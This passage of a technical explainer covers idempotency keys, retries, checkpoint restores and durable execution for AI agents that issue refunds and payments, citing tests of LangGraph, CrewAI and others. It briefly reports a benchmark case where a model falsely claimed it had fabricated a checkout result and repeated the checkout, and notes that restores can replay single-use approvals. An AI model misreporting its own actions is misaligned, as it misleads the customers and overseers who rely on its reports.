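Once the refund is complete, the service stores the result with the key and returns it to any later request that matches. A retry therefore gives the runtime the refund identifier it missed the first time, and the agent can continue normally. Li, describing Stripe's documentation, reports that Stripe returns the original charge when a key is repeated with the same parameters, and an error when the parameters differ.

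Idempotency keys could still fail if the payment service crashes. If the service makes the refund and crashes before it records the key's result, the next attempt may refund the customer again. If it marks the key as complete first and crashes before the refund, the customer gets nothing and every retry returns a false success. In slides for an MCP developers' conference, Munjal gives the standard answer of saving the key and the effect in one database transaction before replying, so that after a crash the database contains both or neither.

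This works as long as the refund is an entry in the service's own database. If the service has to call a bank, it can't include the bank's ledger in its transaction. Like the shop's runtime, the service may then never get a reply, so it needs a key that the bank will recognise. For this reason, AWS recommends passing keys on to each later step and outside system.

Services usually delete old keys so that the table doesn't grow forever. Suppose the payment service keeps keys for 24 hours. The runtime sends a refund request on Friday evening but loses the reply, and an employee restarts the task on Monday morning. The runtime sends the same key again, but the service has deleted it and issues a second refund.

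### Li's proof that keys are enough

Li also proves that keys solve the problem under certain assumptions. The service must act on each key at most once and return the original result for repeats. If a batch stops halfway, a repeat with the same key must resume where it stopped. The caller then resends the request with the same key until a reply confirms it.

Every copy of the request carries the same key, including a slow original and any copy that a queue delivers twice, so at most one copy can take effect. The caller retries until it gets confirmation, so at least one copy does. The request therefore takes effect exactly once in all five of the situations that Li distinguishes.

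In the example with the late commit, the second request at 25 seconds refunds $40 and the service records the key. When the original arrives at 90 seconds, the service recognises the key, returns the stored result and moves no money. The agent doesn't need the lookup at 20 seconds.

This protection depends on several assumptions. The first request must already carry the key. If the runtime sends the refund without one and adds a key after the timeout, the service can't connect the two requests, and the original may still go through as a separate refund. Every retry must also use the same key, so the runtime has to save it before sending anything. Generating a new random key for each attempt gives no protection. The service must keep the key for longer than any copy of the request can be delayed, and it must eventually answer, because no caller can finish a task with a service that stays down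 forever.

A key also can't correct a bad decision. If the agent refunds the wrong order, the key only prevents retries from refunding it again. If the agent reads the same complaint twice and issues a refund with a new key each time, the service treats these as two separate refunds.

### The IETF draft

Services have no common way to accept these keys. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on one for over five years. *I-D Action* (IETF, 2021) announced the working group's first version in July 2021. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a later version, expired on 18 April 2026, and the next version, with the same title (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), did not appear until 22 October. This is the draft's eighth revision, and it expires on 25 April 2027 unless the group renews or replaces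 it. It is still a working draft, so no service has to follow it.

The draft puts the key in a header, a labelled line that accompanies a web request, with the name "Idempotency-Key". It recommends the following replies:

| Request | Recommended reply |
|---|---|
| New key | Carry out the request and reply as usual |
| Known key, same content, first request finished | A reply consistent with the request having been completed |
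| Known key, same content, first request still running | Error 409; the caller can retry without changing anything |
| Known key, different content | Error 422 |
| No key, although the service requires one | Error 400, with a link to the documentation |

The draft lets each service decide whether to compare request content and whether keys expire, but a service that deletes old keys must publish its policy. For other errors, including 500 and 503, Jena and colleagues refer callers to the service's own documentation. A developer must therefore check whether a retry after a 500 error will run the operation again or return the stored error.

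Callers may send the header to any service, but the draft warns that they can't assume the service will respect it. A service that doesn't support keys may ignore the header, accept the refund and return the same success reply as a service that does. The developer won't discover the difference until a retry issues a second refund.

An attacker who guesses another customer's key might receive that customer's stored response. Jena and colleagues recommend using long random identifiers as keys. They also advise services to combine the caller's key with something only the service knows about that caller, so that the same key from someone else doesn't match.

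Many companies already use idempotency keys, but they differ in what they call the key and where they expect it. Jena and colleagues list Stripe, Adyen, Dwolla and WorldPay among those that use a header called "Idempotency-Key". PayPal calls its header "PayPal-Request-Id", and Square expects the key in the body of the request. The IETF has not verified this list. An agent that deals with several payment companies needs code that puts the key in the right place for each.

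### Operations that are safe without a key

Some operations need no key because they are already idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. Under the HTTP standard for web requests, GET (read something), PUT (replace something with a given version) and DELETE are idempotent, while POST (often used to create something) and PATCH (change part of something) are not. Munjal advises developers to design tools that set a final value instead of adding to the current one.

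MCP's web transport sends every tool call as an HTTP POST, whether the tool looks up an order or empties a database, so the method isn't a reliable guide to what an agent's tool does.

Even an idempotent write can do harm if it arrives late. Suppose the runtime marks an order as "partly refunded", times out and sends the same update again, which succeeds. A colleague then closes the order. When the first update arrives, it changes the status back to "partly refunded" and erases the colleague's change. Idempotence guarantees that repeats are harmless only if nobody else has changed the record in between.

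A conditional write that checks the record's version number prevents this, because the first copy to arrive raises the version and any later copy fails. But the runtime may then receive an error even though its first attempt succeeded, so it has to read the record to check whether the new status came from its own write or a colleague's.

Another option is a unique business reference, such as a complaint number. The shop can number its complaints and have its refund system reject a second refund with the same number. The reference can stay in the database as long as the refund does, so it can still stop a duplicate on Monday morning, after a 24-hour key has expired. The repeated request usually gets an "already exists" error instead of the original result, but the runtime can at least learn from the error that a refund exists and where to look for it.

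An idempotency key has to identify the specific action that should happen only once. An order number would be a poor key for refunds, because one order can contain two broken items that each need a refund. The service also has to refuse to perform the action twice for the same key. Many services let callers attach a reference as a note, which helps with looking up the request later but doesn't block duplicates.

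### Services that accept no key

An agent often has to use a service that offers none of this. In Li's simulated services, most actions that create something, including sending an email, opening a support ticket and starting a software deployment, accept no key. Li thinks real services may be worse. One simulated social network also has no way to list existing posts, so an agent whose post times out can't check whether it appeared.

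The operator can keep a table of idempotency keys on the agent's side, as AWS recommends. Before each action, the runtime checks the table for a successful result and, if it finds one, returns that result instead of acting again. This doesn't help after a timeout, because the runtime never received a result to store, so it would send an email again even if the first attempt had succeeded. AWS also advises passing the key to outside systems that support one, which prevents these duplicates. For other systems, the operator's table doesn't make it safe to repeat a timed-out call.

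For such services, the runtime has to choose between sending at most once and sending at least once, depending on whether a duplicate or a missing call would do more harm. A retry is probably better for an email telling a customer about a refund, since two copies are slightly embarrassing but no email may lead to another complaint. If a wire transfer to a supplier times out, the runtime should stop, keep the outcome marked as unknown and have a person check with the bank. If the service has a known limit on delays, the runtime can wait that long and check whether the call went through before retrying or handing it to a person.

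### MCP has a hint but no key

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't provide a standard idempotency key. The revision of 28 July 2026 made large changes to how clients and servers communicate, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no such key among them. The project's schema defines standard fields that accompany every request, such as the protocol version and the client's capabilities, but no idempotency key. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask*, a company newsletter, quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP".

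Model Context Protocol suggests that a client could use a tool's idempotent hint to decide whether to retry after a failure. But the hint only describes the tool and doesn't make a repeated call any safer, so it can't replace an idempotency key.

Each MCP request has an identifier, but it can't serve as an idempotency key because it changes on a retry. If the connection breaks while the client is waiting, the July revision requires the client to reissue the request under a new identifier. Earlier versions let the client reconnect and collect messages it had missed. Removing this feature makes servers simpler to run, since they no longer have to keep track of each connection, but a client that loses the reply to a call like "create_refund" can't collect it later and doesn't know whether the refund was made.

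The same revision introduced a pattern in which the client deliberately sends a call twice. If a tool needs something from the user, such as a confirmation, the server returns a list of questions, and the client sends the original call again with the answers. A refund tool that paid the customer before asking for an email address could pay again on the second call. To prevent this, the developer should make the tool ask all its questions before it changes anything, or make it recognise the second call as a continuation of the first.

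An official extension for long-running tasks helps with some of these cases. The server returns a handle, an identifier that the client can use to check the task's status even after the connection breaks. If the reply containing the handle is lost, though, the client still can't tell whether the server received the request.

Developers can already add a key to a tool as an ordinary input, and Munjal recommends that every MCP tool with side effects require one. A refund tool with such a key could accurately carry the idempotent hint, since a second call with the same inputs, including the key, changes nothing. But each developer has to add the key separately, and clients have no standard way to recognise which input it is. Li proposes that the protocol add a standard key for tools that aren't idempotent, a declared way to check the result of every write, and published limits on lag and delay.

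### When is a retry justified?

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, turn these considerations into a rule for a single decision. A call has timed out, a lookup has found nothing, and the agent must decide whether to retry. They write the rule as:

AdmitRetry(a; o, c) = ProtectedReplay(a, c) ∨ ∀ w ∈ W(o, c): Terminal(w) ∧ EffectFree(w)

Here *a* is the proposed retry, including its key if it has one, *o* is what the caller has observed, such as a timeout followed by an empty lookup, and *c* is what the service guarantees about keys and lookups. W(o, c) is the set of situations that fit both *o* and *c*. The symbol ∨ means "or", so either half of the rule is enough to justify a retry.

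The first half, ProtectedReplay, holds if the retry uses the original key for the same operation with the same content, and the service still has that key and enforces it. Without that protection, the second half requires that the first request has ended for good (Terminal) and changed nothing (EffectFree) in every situation consistent with the evidence. If the request might still be running, the retry is unjustified. Liu and colleagues also don't allow the retry if no situation fits the evidence, for example because the service's replies contradict its own guarantees, since something is then wrong with the caller's information.

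They tested the rule on software tasks, such as opening an issue or publishing a release, but it carries over to the shop's refund. The table shows how much the customer ends up with:

| Decision after an empty lookup | First request failed for good | First request still in flight | First request succeeded, but the lookup was out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | $40 | $40 | $40 |
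| Retry with a different key, or none | $40 | $80 | $80 |
| Don't retry | $0 | $40 | $40 |

Only the first row is right in every column. The second row also gives the right amount if the first request failed, but Liu and colleagues still count that retry as unjustified. The agent had no evidence that the first request had failed, so it got the right amount by luck. A test that checked only the final balance would have passed it.

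An ordinary lookup rarely satisfies the second half of the rule, because a request reported as "not found" may still take effect. The service would need a lookup that distinguishes requests still in progress from those that have failed and can never take effect. Liu and colleagues simulated such a lookup, along with a key store that works perfectly and has a stated retention of 24 hours. They didn't test whether the lookups and key stores of real services are this reliable, or what happens when a key expires.

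The rule also doesn't take cost into account. Suppose a service accepts no keys, and the shop knows from experience that 2% of its timed-out refunds go through. Retrying a $40 refund then costs the shop 80 cents on average, which is less than paying a person to investigate. Liu and colleagues would call that retry unjustified, but a shop could sensibly make it. For a $40,000 transfer to a supplier, the same 2% would cost $800 on average, much more than a phone call to the bank.

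## Why does a restarted agent repeat calls it has already made?

After a timeout, the shop's runtime at least knows that it sent a refund request. After a crash, it may not know even that. Suppose the runtime saves a checkpoint once the agent has read the complaint, and the agent then issues the $40 refund:

| Moment | Refunds at the payment service | Refunds in the latest checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
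| The agent has read the complaint | None | None |
| The refund goes through | $40 | None |
| The runtime crashes before saving again | $40 | None |
| The runtime restarts from the checkpoint and the agent issues the refund | $80 | None |

Repeating the refund after the restart is a reasonable decision, because the agent's saved state doesn't show the first one. In *Safe to Resume?*, a security study of checkpoints in agent software, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) call the first refund an unrecorded external effect.

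When an agent loses the record of a call, it can also leave behind a resource that nobody manages. In one example, an agent creates a new access credential for a cloud service and crashes before it records the identifier. After the restart, it requests another credential and manages that one, while the first stays active and untracked.

The gap depends on how often the runtime saves. LangGraph saves after each "superstep", a round in which it runs every step that is currently due. Microsoft says its Agent Framework also saves only after every component in the round has finished. If a refund takes one second and a search running alongside it takes a minute, the refund isn't recorded until the search finishes. CrewAI, a multi-agent framework, saves by default after each task, and one task can contain many calls.

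In a LangGraph workflow that Wu and colleagues built, one step both submitted a payment and fetched its receipt. When fetching the receipt failed, LangGraph had saved the user's approval but not the payment, so it resumed from the approval and paid again.

Saving first causes the opposite error, because a crash before the refund then leaves the customer without one. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, each in one version that acted first and another that saved first. They forced a failure between the two steps, then resumed the workflow. 90 workflows went wrong when the action came first, and 93 did when the save came first. Changing the order therefore doesn't solve the problem, though these figures don't measure how often real crashes happen between the two steps, because the researchers placed every failure there.

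The same researchers found unrecorded external effects in only 40 of 1,735 runs (2.3%) of ordinary benchmark tasks. Most of those tasks involved local files, test databases or a simulated household, and few made lasting changes through an outside service. An agent that issues refunds all day has many more chances to crash after issuing a refund but before recording it.

### The model writes a new request

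An idempotency key would stop a second refund if the restarted agent sent the same key. Developers can make a conventional program send the same request after a restart, because it runs the same code on the same data from a saved point. An agent's language model generates the request again, so the key may be different.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The model makes up a random reference number and the transfer goes through. A later call crashes the agent, and the framework restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The model requests the transfer again with a different reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000. Each payment looks legitimate in the bank's records.

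Setting the model's "temperature" to zero doesn't reliably prevent this. Temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely word. But Zheng and colleagues cite research showing that rounding differences in the chips that run the model can still change its output.

A restarted model might make a more serious change than using a new reference number. Suppose the shop's agent refunds $40, crashes, and after the restart decides to offer $40 in store credit instead, so the customer gets both. Even preserving the idempotency key wouldn't prevent this, because the refund and the credit are different operations.

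Wu and colleagues measured how often agents change course by restoring each run to a randomly chosen checkpoint and replaying it three times. In 1,174 of the 1,735 runs (68%), a replay diverged in a way that could affect the outcome. This happened in half of the runs even with E2B, a service whose snapshots include all the files and memory of the agent's isolated environment. All the runs used one model, DeepSeek-v4, so the share may differ for others. About a third of the runs showed no such change, so Zheng and colleagues' claim that agents "inevitably" produce different calls after a restore is too strong for an agent's decisions. It is more accurate for calls that include a new random reference number, because two such numbers will practically never match.

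Agents also repeat actions after errors that don't cause a restart. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents that write blocks of code, each of which can make several changes to outside systems. If a block fails halfway, the agent rewrites it and continues. In two thirds of the recoveries that did harm, the agent repeated a change it had already made. In the rest, it deleted user data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. They also ran a pilot of 17 episodes in which the model supplied an identifier with its operations. They detected no reduction in harm, because the model issued a new identifier for the same operation.

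### Ten restores, ten duplicate transfers

To test the bank example, Zheng and colleagues connected Claude Code, running Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, to a simulated bank that detected repeated reference numbers. They placed the checkpoint just before the transfer. All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate transfer, and none of the 10 trials without a restore did.

The comparison shows that the restore triggered the duplicates, but it doesn't isolate the language model's contribution. The model chose the reference number after the checkpoint, and a conventional program that generated a random number at that point would also have paid twice. A programmer can see this mistake in a conventional program's code and move the line that generates the number to before the checkpoint, but there is no such line when the model makes up the number as part of its call.

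Ten trials without a duplicate also can't establish that models never repeat a payment on their own. A model that repeated one transfer in five would still produce no duplicates in ten trials about 11% of the time. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated business software, describes a repeated call with no reported restart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed a checkout and correctly told the customer that the purchase had earned 155 loyalty points. When the customer pressed for details that the tools hadn't returned, the model wrongly claimed that it had made up the result. It also repeated the checkout, which doubled the points balance.

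In addition to their experiment, Zheng and colleagues list problems reported for 12 agent frameworks. LangGraph users reported that tools ran again when an agent resumed, CrewAI users reported resent emails, and users of the automation tool n8n reported repeated charges after retries. Several entries concern other faults, such as an undo button in Cursor that reverted the work of unrelated agents. The list therefore shows that side-effect problems are widespread, but not how often a restore causes them. Zheng and colleagues report that a LangGraph maintainer confirmed the repeated execution and acknowledged that the framework's architecture makes it hard to fix.

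A hostile service that the agent calls after a payment could also provoke the crash deliberately.

### A used approval can come back

Restoring a checkpoint can also give an agent back an approval it has already used. Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for large refunds, given as a single-use token. If the agent uses the token and somebody then restores it to a checkpoint saved between the approval and the refund, the agent has the token again and no record of using it.

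A service that checks only the token's signature, which proves who issued it, will accept the token a second time, while a service that keeps a list of used tokens will reject it. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the service without a list accepted the reused token both times, and the service with a list rejected it every time. Two attempts are few, but the result follows from how each service checks tokens and depends little on what the model does.

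In their scenario, a manager had approved deleting one customer's data, and the reused token led to the deletion of another customer's data. An auditor would find a genuine approval and would have to compare it with the deletion log to notice the second deletion.

The same problem can arise without an agent. In 2024 a user of HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and other secrets, reported that a single-use token had reappeared after a restore from a snapshot.

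### What should a framework guarantee when it resumes?

Frameworks disagree about whether completed work may run again. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, proposes a common contract with six requirements. The examples apply them to the shop:

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation: the run continues from its last saved state | The restored agent has the complaint it had already read |
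| Effect exactly-once: a completed action doesn't run again on the same branch | A crash after the refund doesn't cause another refund |
| Fork determinism: a new answer on a new branch takes effect | A manager who goes back and changes "yes" to "no" gets the result of "no" |
| Checkpoint validity: the framework refuses to save malformed data | A refund amount without a number causes an error at once |
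| Consume-once: an approval releases an action once | A second click on "approve" has no effect |
| Recovery determinism: identical records lead to identical decisions about what to rerun | Two restarts from the same record skip the same steps |

A framework could satisfy the safety side of this contract by never resuming anything. Khan therefore also requires that a run eventually finish. The contract doesn't cover lost replies, which still require idempotency keys.

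Khan tested frameworks against the contract using small Python programs that contained no language model. Each program incremented a counter whenever it performed an action, and some also wrote to a separate ledger that survived a crash. He simulated crashes by raising an error or killing the process. Any repeated action in these tests came from the framework alone, and a model that rewrites its requests would add to the problem.

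Khan is the paper's only author, and he is keeping the repository with the tests and their data private until publication. Reviewers can request access. He has released a package containing his proposed repair, but other researchers can't use it to check all of his measurements. Some of the failures do have independent support, because he reproduced them from bug reports that other developers had filed. He ran the main tests in July 2026 on these versions:

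| Framework | Result | What its documentation leads developers to expect |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Repeated completed work after a crash, but not after a pause for approval | Successful steps don't run again |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated completed work after a restore | Completed work doesn't run again |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Repeated the start of a step in one way of waiting for a person, but not in another | Work before the wait may run again |
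| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Couldn't resume after a crash in the middle of a step | An interrupted run can resume |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Performed no extra actions when he restored the same state twice | The developer stores the saved state |

Khan doesn't count the repetition in LlamaIndex Workflows as a violation, because the framework's manual tells developers to make earlier work "safe to re-execute". LlamaIndex's *durable workflows* says that, by default, the developer also decides when to take a snapshot. If a developer moves a refund workflow there from a framework that reuses completed results, the code may run without error or warning, but an action before the wait can now happen twice.

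The pydantic-graph program performed no action twice because it couldn't continue. In the shop's case, the customer might have the $40 but never receive the email about it. When Khan killed the process while it was waiting between steps, the program resumed correctly and performed each action once. The framework's 2.x versions no longer include the feature he tested.

### CrewAI: two actions, one in the saved state

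According to CrewAI's *Checkpointing*, a run can resume from its last checkpoint "without re-running completed work". Khan tested this with a two-step workflow defined in code, which CrewAI calls a flow. The first step completed, CrewAI saved a checkpoint, and then the second step failed. After the restore, CrewAI ran the first step again.

The external counter recorded two actions, but the flow's own total was 11, the same as it would have been without a repeat. CrewAI had rebuilt the total from its starting value instead of continuing from the saved one. If the first step had refunded $40, the customer would have received $80 while the flow's data recorded only one refund. A developer who checked only that data would conclude that the restore had worked.

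The repeat was visible in CrewAI's older way of saving flows, where the total came to 12 instead of 11. Khan does not call this a violation because the documentation contains no guarantee about repeated work.

He didn't test crews, CrewAI's teams of agents, because they need a live model. His results therefore don't refute the documentation's most specific claim, that a restore skips completed tasks, because it concerns crews. For flows, he found the repeat in every release he tried that could restore a checkpoint, up to 24 July 2026. CrewAI describes checkpointing as an early release that may change. Its documentation for a later version still includes the claim about completed tasks, but that doesn't show whether the behaviour of flows has changed.

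### LangGraph: safe after a pause, unsafe after a crash

When a LangGraph run pauses for a person's approval and then resumes, it reuses the results of the steps it has completed. But Khan found that when a run resumed after a crash, it repeated a completed step even though the step's result was already in storage. This differs from the crash gap described above, in which the runtime has no record of the refund.

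Khan then ran a two-step program five times, killing it after a different one of its five save operations each time. Completed work ran again in all four runs where the program hadn't finished. According to LangGraph's documentation, as Khan quotes it, the framework stores results so that "you don't re-run the successful nodes".

LangGraph's developers have fixed related defects. According to the project's bug reports, some 1.1 releases also repeated work after a pause, and Khan found that version 1.2.9 no longer did. Another defect appeared in all five releases he tried, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9. When he answered an approval request with "true" and then sent "false" to the same checkpoint, LangGraph stored the second answer but acted on the first.

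This happened in all 80 runs with two Claude models making the tool calls, and each time the tool ran again with the old value. So a manager who approved a $40 refund and then went back to correct the decision could cause another $40 refund.

LangChain, however, says that returning to an old checkpoint triggers the pause again and makes LangGraph wait for a new answer. *How to time travel to before interrupt and resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, helps explain the conflict. In the JavaScript version, the old answer stays attached to the checkpoint, and LangGraph reads it before the new one. Khan traced the fault to similar logic in the Python version.

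### One approval, sixteen actions

A duplicate approval that arrives after a LangGraph run has finished has no effect, but two approvals that arrive close together can cause a duplicate refund. If a manager double-clicks "approve" and each click reaches a different copy of the shop's runtime, both copies can read that the refund is awaiting approval and issue it before either records that the approval has been used.

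Khan started two processes that resumed the same paused run at the same time, and the action ran twice in all 10 repetitions. With 16 processes, it ran 16 times in every repetition on both databases he tried. Across 400 trials with 2 to 16 processes, LangGraph performed 2,628 actions, where the contract allows 400. Two processes on separate machines also duplicated the action in all 10 trials.

The approvals don't have to arrive at the same instant. LangGraph doesn't reliably mark an approval as used until the step that it releases has finished, so a slow step leaves more time for a duplicate. Khan measured this with four processes and steps of different lengths:

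| Length of the approved step | Share of processes that acted, arrivals spread over up to 0.5 seconds | Spread over up to 1 second | Spread over up to 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| 0.5 seconds | 100% | 78% | 38% |
| 2 seconds | 100% | 100% | 90% |

With four processes, the correct result would be 25%, meaning that only one of them acted. If the approved step includes a 20-second call to a language model, a second approval that reaches another process during that call can release another refund. LangGraph's saved state afterwards records only one of the two refunds, so the shop would have to check the payment service's records to find the other.

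## How can a crashed task resume without repeating calls?

A restarted agent repeats a refund because its saved state doesn't show the first one, and the payment service may not recognise the repeat because the model has written a new request. A runtime can prevent both problems with an effect log, a durable record of each external call it intends to make and of the result. It handles each call as follows:

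1. The model proposes a call, such as a $40 refund.
2. The runtime saves the exact request in the log with a new idempotency key and marks the call as pending.
3. The runtime sends the request with that key.
4. The runtime saves the reply and marks the call as complete.
5. The runtime passes the reply to the model, which then continues.

After a crash, the runtime reads the log before it queries the model. If a call is complete, the runtime returns the stored reply and sends nothing. If a call is pending, the runtime resends the stored request unchanged, with the same key, and carries on from step 4.

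| When the runtime crashes | Refunded at that moment | Log entry | After the restart | Final refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it saves the call | $0 | None | The model proposes a refund again, and this is the first request the service receives | $40 |
| After saving the call, before sending it | $0 | Pending | The runtime sends the stored request | $40 |
| While the request is on its way | $0 | Pending | The runtime resends it, and the service acts on whichever copy arrives first | $40 |
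| After the refund, before saving the reply | $40 | Pending | The runtime resends it, and the service returns the original result | $40 |
| After saving the reply | $40 | Complete | The runtime gives the model the stored reply | $40 |

The log has to be stored outside anything a checkpoint restores. If the shop restores a snapshot that includes the log, the entry for the refund disappears and the agent can issue the refund again. If the service may have deleted the key by the time the task restarts, the runtime should look up the refund by complaint number before it resends anything.

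A tool can also keep running after the runtime that started it stops. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a comparison of runtime designs, warns that a call reported as interrupted may still complete later. In the runtime it describes, running commands stopped when the program crashed in all three attempts, but continued after a user pressed Stop and after a timeout. If the call is a refund, an idempotency key makes its late completion harmless. The paper suggests testing recovery by killing the runtime at fixed points, such as before, during and after a tool call.

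### A test with 7,513 trials

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a similar runtime. It also saves a record before each call, but after a crash it queries the target system about the action instead of resending it. The target was a simulated store of alerts, tickets and cases that recognised repeated keys. Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, with ten kinds of fault.

In 200 trials with a crash after the action or a repeated request, three simpler runtimes each repeated the action 117 times, while the full runtime never repeated it. When Xu disabled the query that the full runtime makes after a crash, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash followed the action, the runtime couldn't determine whether the action had happened. In the shop's case, the customer would have been refunded exactly $40, but the task would be stuck. The key prevents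 a second refund, but the runtime also needs the reply, or a lookup that replaces it, before the agent can finish.

The full runtime handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one (3 versus 21 on Windows, 42 versus 319 on Linux). A shop that issues a few refunds a minute would hardly notice the difference. Xu's runtime also marked an action as complete only if it could store evidence of the result, so when Xu made that storage fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

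Xu built both the runtime and the target, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. The trials also reused 96 model responses that Xu had recorded, so they did not test what happens when a model writes a new request after a crash, the difficulty that separates agents from conventional programs.

### Where should the key come from?

The runtime can generate a random key and store it, compute a hash (a short value derived from data) of the call's arguments, or build the key from the call's position in the workflow, such as "run 812, step 4, refund". The three methods give different results when the model writes the call again:

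| Situation | Stored random key | Hash of the arguments | Position in the workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The runtime resends the stored call | One refund | One refund | One refund |
| The shop owes two $40 refunds on the same order | Two refunds | One refund, so the customer is $40 short | Two refunds |
| After a restart, the model rewords an email it has already sent | Two emails | Two emails | One email, or an error if the service compares the contents |
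| After a restart, the model adds a lookup before the refund | Two refunds | One refund | Two refunds, because the refund has moved from step 4 to step 5 |

In the last two situations, the runtime queries the model again instead of using the log. A runtime that follows the algorithm reuses the stored call and key, so neither situation arises after an ordinary crash. None of the methods would catch a model that switches from a refund to store credit.

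AWS advises developers to derive idempotency keys by hashing the workflow's identifier, the task type and the request body. It warns against random identifiers because if the runtime generates a new one at each retry, the receiving service can't recognize the retry as a repeat. A random key avoids this problem if the runtime saves it before the first attempt and reuses it.

A personal blog post, tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself*, objects that an agent may repeat a call either because the first attempt timed out or because it wants the action to happen again, and a hash of the arguments is the same in both cases. Adding the workflow's identifier, as AWS does, distinguishes identical calls for two customers' cases, but not identical calls for two broken items in one complaint. The post recommends keys based on a call's position in the workflow. It acknowledges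 that these don't catch the duplicate when an agent decides at two different steps to send the same email, and suggests asking for confirmation when a new call closely resembles a recent one.

Other designs adjust the hash. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

The payload is the content of the call, and the timestamp bucket is a block of time, such as one hour. A second $40 refund the next day gets a new key and goes through. But with hourly buckets, a refund sent at 10:59 also gets a new key when it is retried at 11:01, unless the runtime has stored the old one.

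*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) lets each tool's developer choose which inputs enter the key, and by default returns the stored result for any repeat within 24 hours. For the refund, good inputs would be the complaint number and the broken item's number. For the email, the developer could use the complaint number and the message type but not the wording, so that a reworded copy would match the original. This works only if someone knows in advance which inputs identify the intended action, which is easy for a refund tool and hard for a web browser.

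A system can also tell identical calls apart by counting them. In *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026), a model writes a short program that makes several calls, and the system may have to run a corrected version from the beginning. The system matches each repeated write to the earliest unused entry in its log and returns the stored result. If the log contains two $40 refunds, the program's first two $40 refunds receive those results in order, and a third goes to the service. If the corrected program changes the arguments or order of writes that have already happened, the system stops reusing results and makes the remaining calls one at a time.

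Whatever the method, the runtime should control the key. In Li's simulated services, late requests caused no duplicates in the 432 cases where the agent repeated its original key. Two agents made up a new key for the retry, one by adding "-retry1", and both duplicated the action. Li proposes that the runtime keep one key for each intended action and overwrite any key the model supplies on a retry.

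### Durable execution engines

Durable execution engines such as Temporal, Restate and DBOS record the result of each step a program completes. After a crash, the program runs again from the beginning, but the engine returns the recorded results instead of repeating the completed steps. Normal execution resumes at the first step that has no recorded result.

A checkpoint usually records the state at a boundary, such as the end of a node. *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* (van Dongen, 2026), a Restate blog post, gives the example of a tool that calls an API, sends an email and writes to a database. If the process dies after the email, an agent that restarts from the last checkpoint repeats the API call and the email before writing to the database. If each call is recorded as its own step, the program resumes at the database write. Restate sells the alternative it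 recommends, but Khan's crash tests support the criticism of checkpoints in LangGraph and CrewAI.

This method normally requires a program to take the same path each time, but a language model's replies may vary, so the engine has to record them too. In *Durable AI Loops* (2025), Restate developers Ewen, van Dongen and Shilman show how to wrap both model calls and tool calls as recorded steps. They note that parallel tool calls need extra code, because the calls may replay in a different order. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a similar system that finds each recorded reply by a hash of the request. The system's strict mode detects code whose behaviour can change between runs, such as code that reads the current time.

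A new version of the code can also change the meaning of a recorded result. Van Dongen describes a fraud tool that rates transactions from 0 to 10 in its old version and from 0 to 100 in its new one. An agent that records a 10 from the old version, the highest score, and resumes on the new code would treat a highly suspicious transaction as safe. Restate therefore finishes each run on the version that started it.

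### Why the guarantee weakens at a payment company

DBOS's *Durable Execution for Building Crashproof AI Agents* claims that a refund process built on the company's engine can resume with "no duplicate refunds". The accompanying code marks a purchase as refunded in a database but never calls a payment company. The engine can commit a change and the record of that step together when the change is in a database that DBOS controls.

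No engine can do the same with Stripe's ledger. If the refund goes through and the process crashes before the engine records it, the engine runs the step again. According to Khan, Temporal may run such a step more than once. Khan also says that both Temporal and DBOS leave it to the developer to protect external actions with an idempotency key.

The developer also has to generate that key in a step before the refund, so that the engine has already recorded it and the refund step uses the same key if it runs again.

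Khan tested DBOS by killing a program while it waited for an approval. After the restart, DBOS reused the completed step's result, and the action happened only once. The test shows an advantage over LangGraph's checkpoints, but it doesn't cover a crash after a refund but before DBOS records it, because Khan killed the program after DBOS had recorded the step. DBOS took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph's checkpoints to process an approval.

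### The transactional outbox

A crash can also leave the shop's own database with the wrong refund status. If the runtime marks the order as refunded and crashes before it contacts the payment service, the database shows a refund that has not been sent. If it contacts the payment service first, a crash can leave the customer with $40 and the order not marked as refunded.

A transactional outbox closes this gap. In one transaction, the runtime sets the order's status to "refund requested" and adds a row with the refund request and its idempotency key to the outbox table. A separate program then makes the call and marks the row as sent. Once the payment service confirms the refund, that program changes the order's status to "partly refunded".

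The outbox prevents the shop from losing a refund it has decided to make, but not from sending it twice. If the sending program crashes after the refund but before it marks the row, it will make the call again when it restarts, so every call must include the key stored in the row. The outbox table must also be in the same database as the order so that one transaction can cover both.

### When the service accepts no key

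A log can still prevent some duplicates at a service that ignores keys. Xu's runtime reserves an action in its log, then marks it as in flight just before sending it. If the runtime restarts and finds an email reserved but not marked, it can safely send the email because it never tried to before the crash. If the email is marked as in flight, it may or may not have gone out.

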